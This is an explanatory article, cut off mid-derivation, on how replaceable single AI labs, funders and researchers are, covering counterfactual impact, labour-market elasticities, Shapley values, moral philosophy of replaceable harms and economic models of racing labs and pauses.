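# Replaceability and the influence of single actors on the development of advanced AI

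## What it means for an actor to be replaceable

Replaceability is the degree to which others would have done the same thing if a given actor had not. In the debate about advanced AI, the actor may be a company, a government, a funder or a researcher, and the question is how much its choices affect when powerful systems arrive or what they are like. If a company declines to build something, a competitor may build it within weeks, or nobody may build it. The company's decision may also prompt the competitor to hold back.

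On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as people intend). Its rivals kept working. The day before, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). But Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026).

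These two judgements are compatible. Amodei was measuring what the delay costs Anthropic against its rivals, and Lifland what it changes for the world.

### Counterfactual influence

Lifland was estimating counterfactual influence, the difference between what happens given an actor's choice and what would have happened if the actor had chosen otherwise. The careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours popularised the idea with the example of a surgeon, which it revisited in *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)*. The surgeon performs 100 life-saving operations, but if the surgeon had chosen another career, the hospital would probably have hired someone else, who would have saved many of the same patients. If the replacement would have saved 90 of them, the surgeon's true effect is the ten lives that nobody else would have saved.

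The surgeon's counterfactual influence can vary. If the replacement would have saved all 100, the surgeon is fully replaceable and has no counterfactual influence on the number of survivors. Influence can also be negative, as 80,000 Hours points out, when someone takes a job and does it worse than the next candidate would have. People tend to misuse the argument by assuming that if the true figure is below 100, it must be close to zero.

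### Timing and character

A surgeon's impact can conveniently be measured by lives saved alone, but measuring an actor's influence on AI requires at least two measures. The timing effect is how much earlier or later a capability arrives because of that actor. The character effect is how much the actor changes what advanced AI is like (its safeguards, values, openness or ownership), regardless of when it arrives.

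Suppose lab A reaches some capability in January, and lab B would reach it in May whatever A did. If A delays its work, the first system arrives later by the length of the delay or by four months, whichever is shorter.

| What lab A does | First system arrives | Timing effect | Whose safeguards it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on | January | None | A's |
| Delays two months | March | Two months | A's |
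| Delays six months | May | Four months | B's |
| Never existed | May | Four months | B's |

Removing A altogether delays the first system by at most four months, but that system then has B's safeguards instead of A's. The difference could be large if A tests whether its models can help with biological weapons and B does not. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that where many actors can build powerful AI, *how* they build it matters enormously, because the chance of misuse or loss of control depends on the developers' safeguards and on their willingness to hold a model back.

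B's system appears in May in every row of the table, so A's careful work in January doesn't prevent B's careless model from being available four months later. If the danger is that a criminal will use whichever model is least protected, A's safeguards lower that risk only if B copies them or if people use A's system to defend against misuse of B's. Going first matters more where the first system sets the standard, or where its owner gains a lead that later entrants can't close. A character effect therefore depends on the type of risk as well as on how different the labs are.

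The four-month figure also assumes that B would get there in May whatever A did. Without A, B might hire A's researchers, win its customers and get there in March, in which case four months is too high. Or B might have been relying on spillover from A, meaning knowledge or capability that passes between developers through publications, staff moves, imitation or training on a rival's outputs. B might also have been hurrying because A was ahead. Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's efforts to lead on safety also induce others to race towards superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. If B was relying on A or hurrying because of it, removing A would delay B past May, and the difference would be more than four months.

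If a third lab, C, would get there in September, removing B alone leaves the first arrival in January. Removing A alone moves it to May, and removing both moves it to September, so B accounts for four months once A has stopped, though it had no effect on timing by itself. In voting theory's terms, A is pivotal for the date (its choice alone changes the outcome, given what the others do), and B becomes pivotal only after A drops out. This is why unilateral restraint, where one developer slows down and the others stay free to continue, can achieve little even when a common rule binding all of them would achieve a great deal. Amodei made the same distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but left limits on the pace of progress to agreement among companies and, beyond that, among governments.

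### What a few months are worth

A four-month delay is short in the history of a technology, but it can determine whether a patient survives. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a medical capability would prevent some number of deaths each month, delaying it by four months results in four times that many deaths, which faster progress afterwards can't reverse.

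The same arithmetic works in the other direction for someone who expects disaster. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considered a separate promise by Anthropic, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors. He assumed six more generations before humans lose control and no progress during the waits, in which case the promise would delay the loss of control by 84 days. Häggström writes that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, but he finds the offer dismal when the company could abandon the project instead.

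Developers and governments can also use the interval, and how useful it is depends on when it comes. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to display the failures that safety researchers most need to study. He thinks that in 2026, an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts' older *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a similar argument in its list of objections to delay, that safety work is probably better when done just before a dangerous system is built, so it might be best to get close and then stop. If that is right, a month's delay shortly before such a system is built is worth several months' delay early on.

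A postponement can also delay AI progress by less than its own length. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's postponement of weeks caused a delay of only days, because Anthropic postponed one stage of training and continued the rest of its research. He suspects that his model slightly understates the delay. A wait repeated for every model has a larger effect. He estimates that the 14-day rule, if kept up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one. It explains that research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly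 behind. All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. They are all far shorter than the delay of a year or two that Amodei hopes for.

In the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay against halting development, one participant suggested a less obvious way that the effect of a delay could be offset. After a temporary slowdown, progress may partly catch up with its old trend, so powerful AI would arrive later but the last stretch before it would be shorter. If safety work is most useful during that stretch, a delay could reduce the most useful time for it even while adding months overall.

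Character effects do not fade on the same schedule. Once a developer has released an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, even though a rival would have reached the same capability by May.

### Whose choices are at issue

Labs are the obvious actors, since they decide what to train, when to release it and with what safeguards. A government can set binding rules for every developer in its territory and control what its companies sell abroad. No other government can pass those laws for it, though foreign developers may fill whatever gap the laws leave. Funders decide which projects get money. Money looks like the most replaceable input when there is plenty of it. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026),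 and it is hard to believe that any one buyer of those shares was pivotal. An early backer of a company that everyone else turned down is harder to replace.

In September 2026, the heads of several rival companies said that AI development needed to slow down, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, as Huamani and Chan reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The order of events doesn't show whether the executives would have spoken up if the researcher had not resigned.

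As of December 2026, the three leading companies are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose DeepMind division makes Gemini. They are frontier labs, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI competes with them. Chinese developers, several of which have open-weight models, are some way behind. According to ABC News, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

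### Evidence about a world that did not happen

Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic, or with a different American government. 80,000 Hours considers the counterfactual very hard to know even for ordinary jobs, where a candidate can at least ask the employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. The AI industry has no equivalent of an employer to ask, and it has no control group because there are few labs and they constantly react to one another.

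The remaining evidence is indirect. Economists and philosophers can reason about who would step in. Researchers can use formal models to derive how rivals with certain goals should respond, but the results are only as good as the assumptions about those goals. In many cases in the history of science, two people made the same discovery at about the same time, which hints at how often a missing discoverer would have mattered. Analysts can measure the catch-up lag, the time between one developer reaching a capability level and another reaching it, but only in a world where the leader exists and the follower can learn from it. Case histories of single decisions, and of one government's export policy, show what happened next, but what would have happened otherwise is a matter of judgement.

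Insiders can testify about whether an actor is replaceable, but many have a stake in the answer, which doesn't in itself make their claims wrong. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, believes that a carefully run Anthropic could make the industry safer than it would be without the company. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) argues against one-sided pauses in *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post that the AI start-up Mechanize sponsored, though he promises readers that his views are independent of the sponsor.

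### The two positions

The argument that single actors matter little is roughly that several companies are within months of one another, draw on the same science and pool of talent, and face the same pressure from customers and investors. If one disappeared, its people, customers and capital would go to the others. Advanced AI would then be delayed by no more than the gap to the next lab, and competition would push the remaining companies towards much the same product. *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and calls for tools to pace the whole field.

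Many who argue this way think the leading actors are replaceable in timing but not in character. Decker expects that if the leading companies paused, the trailing ones would catch up and companies would adopt riskier strategies. This treats the leaders as replaceable in timing but implies a large character effect, because who leads matters only if the leaders are more careful. The blogger Scott Alexander relied on the same combination in an essay against what he called SURA, "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause, thinks it unlikely, and fears that careful companies and employees who quit now would wreck the best fallback. This fear would be unfounded if careful labs were replaceable in every respect, because they could then stop without doing any harm.

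The opposing case is that so few people make the important decisions that each of them can change what the others do. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company's earlier choice to hold back a model with strong hacking abilities shifted the politics of AI in a way that the abilities alone probably would not have. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that one lab publicly stop its capability research and resume if nobody follows, which would limit what it loses by trying. The pseudonymous CA23 (2026), who severely criticizes Anthropic's strategy in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, still grants that the company has probably made some of its competitors' safety practices better than they would otherwise have been.

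Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning itself in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and that "we are the good guys, so we should accelerate" fails this test. Every lab can say this about itself, and if they all do, each lab's forecast that the others will race comes true partly because the labs act on it.

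In the example of the labs above, the first camp assumes that B's date will stay in May if A stops, or expects it to come earlier. The second camp thinks A could delay B's date by stopping, if it does so publicly and gives up enough.

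## Reasoning about substitutes: jobs, shared credit and responsibility

The claim that rivals would fill the gap left by one AI lab has the same form as an older claim about jobs, that if one candidate turns down a job, someone else will take it. Philosophers and economists have examined the older claim closely, and some of the people who popularised it have since retreated from its strongest version.

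### The argument in career choice

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives a version in which a graduate called Sophie can work as a doctor for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away two-thirds of it. As with the surgeon, someone almost as good would take the charity job if she turned it down, so most of the benefit would happen without her. Her donations are harder to replace, because whoever took the higher-paid job instead of her would probably give away very little.

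MacAskill extended the argument to jobs that many people consider harmful. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she displaces another engineer who would have caused about the same emissions, and possibly more, since Sophie cares about the climate and the typical applicant does not. Nobody is worse off, and her donations make some people better off. He excluded what he called reprehensible careers, such as contract killing. A researcher who thinks the race to build powerful AI is dangerous can use the same argument to justify joining it.

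Early on, 80,000 Hours sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In 2015 its co-founder Benjamin Todd apologised, and said he worried that this simple version of the argument had discouraged people from joining good organisations. Even if a replacement would have done half the harm, the other half may still be large. Todd added that the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, that the person who gets the offer is often much better than the runner-up, and that the runner-up can then work elsewhere.

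An applicant who is more able than the runner-up has more reason to take a good job and less reason to take a harmful one, because a lab gets more done with the best applicant than with the second best. MacAskill's defence of the petrochemical engineer holds only if she does no more harm than her replacement would, and a talented researcher who works hard at speeding up AI probably fails that condition.

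### How many jobs one more worker adds

The simple argument assumes that an employer has a fixed number of posts. In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Ben Kuhn objected that many firms have no such quota. The trading firm Jane Street, for instance, hired as many qualified people as it could find, a practice Kuhn calls threshold hiring. Anyone who turned the firm down therefore left it with one fewer employee.

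For employers that respond to wages in the usual way, the answer lies between zero and one. Let D(w) be the number of workers that employers want at wage w, and S(w) the number of people already willing to work at that wage. At the start, D(w) = S(w). When one more person joins, the wage has to change by some small amount dw to bring the two sides back into balance:

D′(w) · dw = S′(w) · dw + 1

D′ is negative, because employers want fewer workers when wages are higher, so dw = −1 / (S′ + |D′|). The wage falls slightly, and total employment rises by D′ · dw, which equals |D′| / (S′ + |D′|). Multiplying the top and bottom by the wage and dividing by the number of workers turns these slopes into elasticities, meaning the percentage change in the number of workers for each one per cent change in the wage:

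extra employment = |demand elasticity| / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

In a market of 1,000 workers with a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, a newcomer raises supply by 0.1 per cent, and the wage falls by about 0.067 per cent. At the lower wage, the equivalent of about 0.33 of an existing worker leaves for other work, and employers want about 0.67 more workers, which is the newcomer's net addition to the total. If the two elasticities are swapped, the net addition is about 0.33 of a worker.

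The figure of two-thirds of a job per newcomer is an average. Most firms would not notice a wage change this small, so a single newcomer may change nothing, or may lead a firm to create a job. If 1,000 newcomers would create 670 jobs between them, the expected effect of each is 0.67 jobs. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses this reasoning to make rough estimates for several kinds of work.

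| Labour market | Jobs that one entrant adds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Professions with a fixed number of licences or training places | About 0 | The cap determines how many people work |
| Banking and consultancy | Less than 0.5 | Workers can easily move to other industries |
| Qualified doctors in Britain | About 0.5 | Neither side responds much to wages |
| Charities | 0.5 to 1 | People who want this work stay when pay falls |
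| Specialised employers that can't fill their posts | Close to 1 | The entrant displaces nobody |

Todd, in a comment on Kuhn's essay, put the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had published his own analysis of replaceability in 2013, doubted that threshold hiring is much of an exception, even though a firm that hires this way seems to have unlimited room. He argued that a firm wants anyone who will earn it more than they cost, and that how much a recruit can earn it depends on how crowded the whole sector is. Hiring thresholds therefore rise as people enter the sector and fall as people leave, which offsets part of the effect of each person's decision.

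Kuhn also objected that hiring is too opaque for anyone to work out what would have happened otherwise. Christiano replied that this doesn't justify assuming that one more applicant means one more worker. He would start from the supply-and-demand answer and move away from it only with good evidence. This seems right, since not knowing the details of a market is no reason to prefer either extreme.

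However, 80,000 Hours found few studies of particular occupations, and those it found disagree. One study of nurses estimated the elasticity of supply to a single hospital at between 1.3 and 3.8, and a later one estimated it at 0.1. If the elasticity of demand is 1, an extra nurse would add 0.2 to 0.4 of a job by the first estimate and 0.9 by the second.

This literature contains no measured elasticity for frontier AI researchers, but the formula shows which conditions matter. Expertise takes years to acquire, so higher pay can't quickly produce more experts. This makes supply to the field inelastic, which raises the figure, as do unfilled posts. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* suggests that a machine learning expert willing to work for a government or a small charity will probably find a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours reckons that having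 few employers in a market also raises the figure a little, because a dominant employer has to consider how each hire affects everyone else's wages.

Other features lower the figure. 80,000 Hours expects firms that depend on specialised knowledge to have inelastic demand for workers, because they can't easily replace that knowledge. If a lab has too few chips to run more experiments, it may also have little use for another researcher at any wage.

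How much one person's choice changes the number of workers depends heavily on whether we count one lab or the whole field. Researchers can move between labs more easily than outsiders can become researchers, so the supply of workers to any one lab is much more elastic than the supply to the field. With a demand elasticity of 0.5, each person who joins adds 0.83 of a worker if the supply elasticity is 0.1, but only 0.2 if it is 2. A researcher who leaves lab A for another profession might therefore barely change the size of A, which can recruit from lab B, while the field loses most of one worker.

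The formula also measures jobs, but the amount of research done is what matters. As AI systems take over research tasks, labs may find it easier to switch between people and machines. Their demand for people would then be more elastic, so by the formula a departure would reduce human employment by more, even though research would slow by less because the lab could replace the person with machines.

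### Where the displaced candidate goes

Suppose a software developer takes a job at charity A. The runner-up goes to charity B instead and displaces a slightly weaker developer, who goes to charity C. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* uses this chain to argue that a strong applicant can improve several organisations at once.

Suppose four developers would produce 10, 9, 8 and 7 units of work a year in any of the three posts, and the newcomer is the best of them. A now gets 10 units instead of 9, B gets 9 instead of 8, and C gets 8 instead of 7. The total gain is three units, although comparing the newcomer with the runner-up at A would show a gain of only one. The intermediate steps cancel, so the total gain equals the newcomer's 10 units minus the 7 produced by the person at the end of the chain, who now does something else.

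If C would otherwise have had nobody, the last step is worth eight units instead of one, and the whole chain is worth ten. The newcomer then adds as much as if no one else had applied to A, even though A could easily have filled the post. A long queue of applicants for one job is therefore poor evidence that the person hired is replaceable.

The chain works in reverse when someone refuses a job. If a researcher turns down a frontier lab, the lab may hire someone from a university or an AI safety group, which then has to find a replacement. The lab may lose almost nothing while the safety group loses a researcher. That would be a character effect, because the lab's work would continue at nearly the same speed while less work went into making the results safe. Conversely, the runner-up for a safety job may take a job speeding up AI development, in which case the person who took the safety job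 has added less than it seems.

People's reasons for choosing jobs matter as well as their skills. 80,000 Hours credits Christiano with the point that workers choose jobs partly for the good they expect to do, and infers that the supply of workers to charities is inelastic because committed workers stay when pay falls. Reluctance to do harmful work should affect a labour market too. If most AI researchers would refuse a certain kind of project, an employer couldn't replace one who refuses simply by offering the job to the next applicant.

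### Credit when either lab would have been enough

Two labs, A and B, each release a harmful system, and either release alone would have caused all of the harm. If A had held back, B would still have caused it, so A's counterfactual influence is zero, and so is B's for the same reason. But if both had held back, there would have been no harm, so together they caused all of it.

The Shapley value, a measure from cooperative game theory, divides the total differently. It averages what each participant adds on arrival across every order in which they could have arrived. Whichever of labs A and B arrives first causes the whole harm, and the other adds nothing. Each lab comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of half the harm.

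The method also works when the labs differ. In the earlier example, A would reach a capability in January, B in May and C in September. A and B together bring the date forward by eight months, but their counterfactual effects are four months for A and zero for B, so four months are credited to neither. The Shapley values take C's September date as given and average each lab's contribution over the two orders in which A and B can be added. A contributes eight months if added first and four if added second, an average of six. B contributes four months if added first and none if added second, an average of two, so the shares add up to the full eight months.

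In *Shapley values* (2019), Nuño Sempere argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. It is the only measure in which the shares always add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal shares, anyone who never makes a difference gets nothing, and the order in which people act doesn't matter. By Shapley values, Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, whereas by counterfactual impact neither gets any. Sempere also imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, where the first release does all the damage. Each can truthfully say that the other nine would have done it anyway, but by Shapley values each is responsible for a tenth of the damage.

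His practical argument is that choosing projects by counterfactual impact can lead people to the wrong ones. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10. If Alice and Bob both fund P, each can claim all 15 units, since P would have failed if either had not contributed. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each can claim only 10, but the world gets 20 units instead of 15. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for funding P and 10 each for funding Q and R, so the higher Shapley values correspond to the better outcome.

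But this works only if they both switch. If Bob has already paid for half of P, Alice can complete it and produce 15 units or fund Q and produce 10, but she would wrongly choose Q if she compared the Shapley values of 7.5 and 10. Parfit (1984) describes a similar error in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*. A hundred miners are trapped by rising water. Four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that will save them, and four are on their way. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If all five go to the mine, each can claim a fifth of the rescue, or twenty lives. A fifth rescuer who wants the largest share therefore goes to the mine, and the ten other people die even though the miners would have been saved without her.

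Parfit was criticising a simple equal split, but the Shapley value also credits each of the five rescuers with saving twenty lives, because any four of them would have been enough. A defender of the Shapley value can avoid the mistake by treating the other four as already committed. That leaves only one person's choice open, and as Sempere notes, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value when there is a single agent. When everyone else's choice is settled, the ordinary counterfactual is the right guide to what to do, even if it distributes credit unfairly afterwards.

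Shapley values are more useful to people who can decide together. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls them the correct way to think about counterfactual value, but specifically where people cooperate. Rival labs mostly don't. If B has made up its mind, A can't work out from its half of the blame whether holding back would help. If B is still deciding and A will influence it, A needs a forecast of B's response, which the Shapley value does not provide.

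The shares also depend on how one counts the participants. Suppose A consists of two teams that needed each other to build its system, while B could still build one alone. Counting the teams separately raises B's share from a half to two-thirds and leaves A's teams with a sixth each, though the labs are unchanged. In Sempere's example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders in India, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one participant and about 45,000 if it counts as ten.

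### Whether a willing replacement excuses the act

Jonathan Glover examined the excuse in a 1975 paper, later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003). His main example is a scientist who agrees that it would be better if nobody developed chemical weapons, but who takes a job developing them because another scientist would otherwise do it. Glover points out that the same excuse could be used to defend working as a hired killer or a torturer, since somebody will always be willing to do those jobs.

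Glover nevertheless defends a consequentialist answer, on which the rightness of an act depends on its results. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) summarises his view as being that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong, but such acts are rarer than people suppose. The scientist who refuses the job could do useful research instead, which the replacement might not have done. Refusing on principle may also slightly change what other scientists consider acceptable, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking hypocritical. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to lie for years, which may make them less honest in the rest of their life. Glover concedes that these side effects won't always be enough to make taking the job wrong. It might be permissible for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

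*The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017) reports experiments in which participants did not use the excuse to justify a selfish act when a social norm condemned the act, but were more inclined to be selfish in replaceable positions when there was no norm. This gives some support to Glover's point about the influence of refusals, since a refusal that helps to establish a norm may make the next person less willing to step in. Replaceability may also affect how people judge others. In *If not me, then who?* (2024), Sarah Wu and Tobias Gerstenberg developed a model that predicts that people will hold someone more responsible the harder it would have been to replace them. These findings describe how people assign blame but do not show whether they are right to.

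Many contributions to a harm are tiny but not zero. In Glover's best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has perceptibly harmed anyone. Yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm. He distinguishes this from an election, where a vote that doesn't change the winner has no effect on the result.

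Work on AI could resemble either case. If each researcher at a lab brings a dangerous capability forward by a few hours, their contributions add up like the beans, and "it would have happened anyway" is false for some of the time gained. If all that matters is whether anyone releases a dangerous model, a second release is more like a surplus vote.

People often reply to the scientist by asking what would happen if everyone did the same, which is close to Vitalik Buterin's test for labs that think they are the good guys. Glover rejects this kind of test. Drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a full description of the act has to include the fact that an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. The question is then what would happen if every scientist *in that position* accepted, and the answer is the same as for one scientist alone. If the description leaves out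 what other people will do, following the test can lead to disaster. A country in a balance of terror might conclude that it should disarm because it would be good if all countries did, and then be the only country that has disarmed.

Non-consequentialists deny that outcomes alone determine whether an act is right. 80,000 Hours notes that most of them think it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do so anyway. Bernard Williams developed a different objection with the case of George, a chemist who opposes chemical weapons. A weapons laboratory offers George a job, and if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the work with far more zeal. A consequentialist would probably tell him to accept. Williams thinks that George's deepest commitments give him a strong reason to refuse, because a person's own actions matter apart from the overall result.

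Williams accepted that other considerations can outweigh integrity. In another of his cases, Jim can shoot one captive to stop a captain from shooting all twenty. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it, but objected to how easy utilitarians found the question. MacAskill accepts Williams's verdict on George but doubts that it covers many ordinary careers, because plenty of people have no deep commitment against the work, and others oppose it only because they have misjudged its effects. He cites Friedrich Engels, who worked for a capitalist firm to support Karl Marx, and Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the money to save 1,200 Jews.

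These examples give weaker support for taking an ordinary job at an AI lab. Schindler deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than a replacement would have, and few people join a lab to slow it down. An employee who hopes to make the lab safer is more like Schindler, but only if they change what the lab does.

In 1984 Parfit argued that two people can both act wrongly even if neither makes a difference to the outcome. In his example, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes him worse off, given the other, but Parfit held that each is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. To exclude bystanders, he defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If two labs would each have caused the same harm without the other, that group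 includes both.

Parfit saw that there isn't always a single smallest group. If five rescuers stand on the platform and four are enough, any two of them could have prevented the rescue by leaving. The same problem can arise with labs. Suppose a dangerous race will happen only if at least two of three labs take part. Any two could prevent it by staying out, so there are three smallest groups, and the definition doesn't determine which one is responsible.

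Four years later, in a rough draft titled *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) changed his mind. He argued that we never need to appeal to what a group does together, because we can judge each act by the effects that the person had reason to expect. If X and Y each shot without knowing about the other, each was attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot, each made the other's shot more likely by agreeing. The expected harm of a single shot disappears only if each was already certain that the other would shoot, and even then Parfit thought that a bad motive could deserve blame.

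This makes the excuse depend on how certain the replacement is. A lab that says its rivals will go ahead whatever it does is claiming the certainty that X and Y would need. Parfit compares two kinds of situation in which everyone is doing the worse thing. In a "flat valley", changing course alone makes no difference, so even a slight chance that enough others will follow is reason enough to try. On a "lower peak", changing course alone makes things worse, so a person should do it only if the others are likely enough to follow. If a careful lab would lose its lead by pausing and a careless one would take over, the careful lab is on a lower peak.

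## Models of how rivals respond when one lab slows down

A lab deciding whether to pause needs to forecast what its rivals would do. Economists have built models that predict this under stated assumptions. The easiest starting point is a race in which rivals don't react at all, because the effect of losing one lab can then be calculated with simple arithmetic.

### A race in which nobody reacts

Suppose n labs are looking for the same breakthrough. Each works independently and finds it at a constant rate of λ per year, so a lab on its own would take 1/λ years on average. The rates of the n labs add up, and the first success comes after an average of 1/(nλ) years. If one lab leaves, the average wait rises to 1/((n−1)λ), and the difference is

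average delay = 1/((n−1)λ) − 1/(nλ) = 1/(λn(n−1))

With λ = 1/6, a single lab would need six years on average.

| Labs at the start | Average wait | Average wait after one leaves | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 6 | 1 year | 1.2 years | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 7.2 months | 8 months | 0.8 months |

When one lab leaves a three-lab race, two times out of three it would have lost anyway, so its departure changes nothing. In the remaining third of cases it would have won, and it takes another three years on average for one of the others to succeed. The expected delay is a third of three years, which is the one year in the table. "Someone else would have got there first" can therefore be true most of the time even though the expected delay is long.

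When several labs leave together, the delay is longer than the sum of the delays each would cause by leaving alone. If one of six labs leaves, the average wait rises from 12 months to 14.4. If three leave, it rises to 24 months, a delay five times as long.

A temporary pause has a smaller effect. If one lab stops for d years and then resumes at its old rate, the average delay is

(1 − e^(−(n−1)λd)) / (λn(n−1))

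For short pauses this is close to d/n, so if one of three labs stops completely for six weeks, the breakthrough is delayed by about two weeks. Longer pauses have diminishing returns, because another lab will probably succeed in the meantime. With λ = 1/6, a three-year pause by one of the three labs delays the breakthrough by less than eight months. If all three paused, the delay would be the full three years.

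The formula assumes that the labs are equally strong and independent of one another. If one lab instead accounts for half of the same combined rate and the other two for a quarter each, losing the strongest lab adds two years to the wait, and losing one of the others adds eight months. The labs may also be waiting for the same thing, such as a new generation of chips. They would then all succeed at about the same time, and losing one would matter less than the formula implies.

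If the remaining labs absorbed the departing lab's people and chips and used them equally well, the combined rate of progress would not fall and there would be no delay. But if those labs had been learning from the departing lab's work, losing that source would slow them down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that American limits on AI would slow Chinese developers too, because they would have weaker models to train on and worse algorithms to steal.

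The remaining labs may also change their pace. If one of three labs left, the other two would each have to work 50 per cent faster to make up for it. If they each worked a third slower instead, the average wait would rise to four and a half years, and the departure would cause a delay of two and a half years rather than one.

### Why a lab turns down a delay that would benefit everyone

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of how labs' incentives interact. In it, several teams each decide how much safety to give up for speed, and the value of finishing first weakens their incentive to be careful. Each team decides only once, so no team can slow down and see whether the others follow.

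The economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a more detailed model to calculate how strong this pressure might be. The model has three labs during takeoff, the period when AI speeds up its own development. Takeoff begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab devotes 5 per cent of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between serving customers and capability research, in a proportion it chooses once and keeps throughout.

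In the model, a lab at full speed spends 50 per cent of its computing power on capability research and takes 18 months to get through takeoff. Halving that share lengthens takeoff only to about 22 months. The delay is small because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it by the time it reaches each level, and because research has diminishing returns to computing power.

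In Gan's model, a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's business could happen at any time during takeoff. The monthly hazard rises with model capability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Gan adds it up over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard H, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is about 1.39 and the probability is 75 per cent.

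Slowing down gives researchers more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs exposure to risk at each level. The net benefit of one more month, V, is the amount by which it reduces H. If V is 0.083 (8.3 per cent), one more month would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 per cent.

A lab that is racing accepts one more month only if

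V ≥ Nr + κ(N−1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate, or the cost of receiving the same value a month later | 0.25% |
| κ | Advantage of a head start: each month multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| π | Share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner as a prize | 0.5 |

The condition comes from comparing what one lab gains and loses by taking an extra month alone. Gan assigns a third of the industry's hazard to each lab, so the delay reduces the total by only V/3. The lab loses 0.25 per cent of its expected value because the money comes later. It also loses ground to its rivals. Its chance of winning the prize falls by about 1.7 percentage points from one in three, which costs it another 2.5 per cent of its expected value. In symbols, V/N must be at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives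 the condition above:

V ≥ 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3% a month

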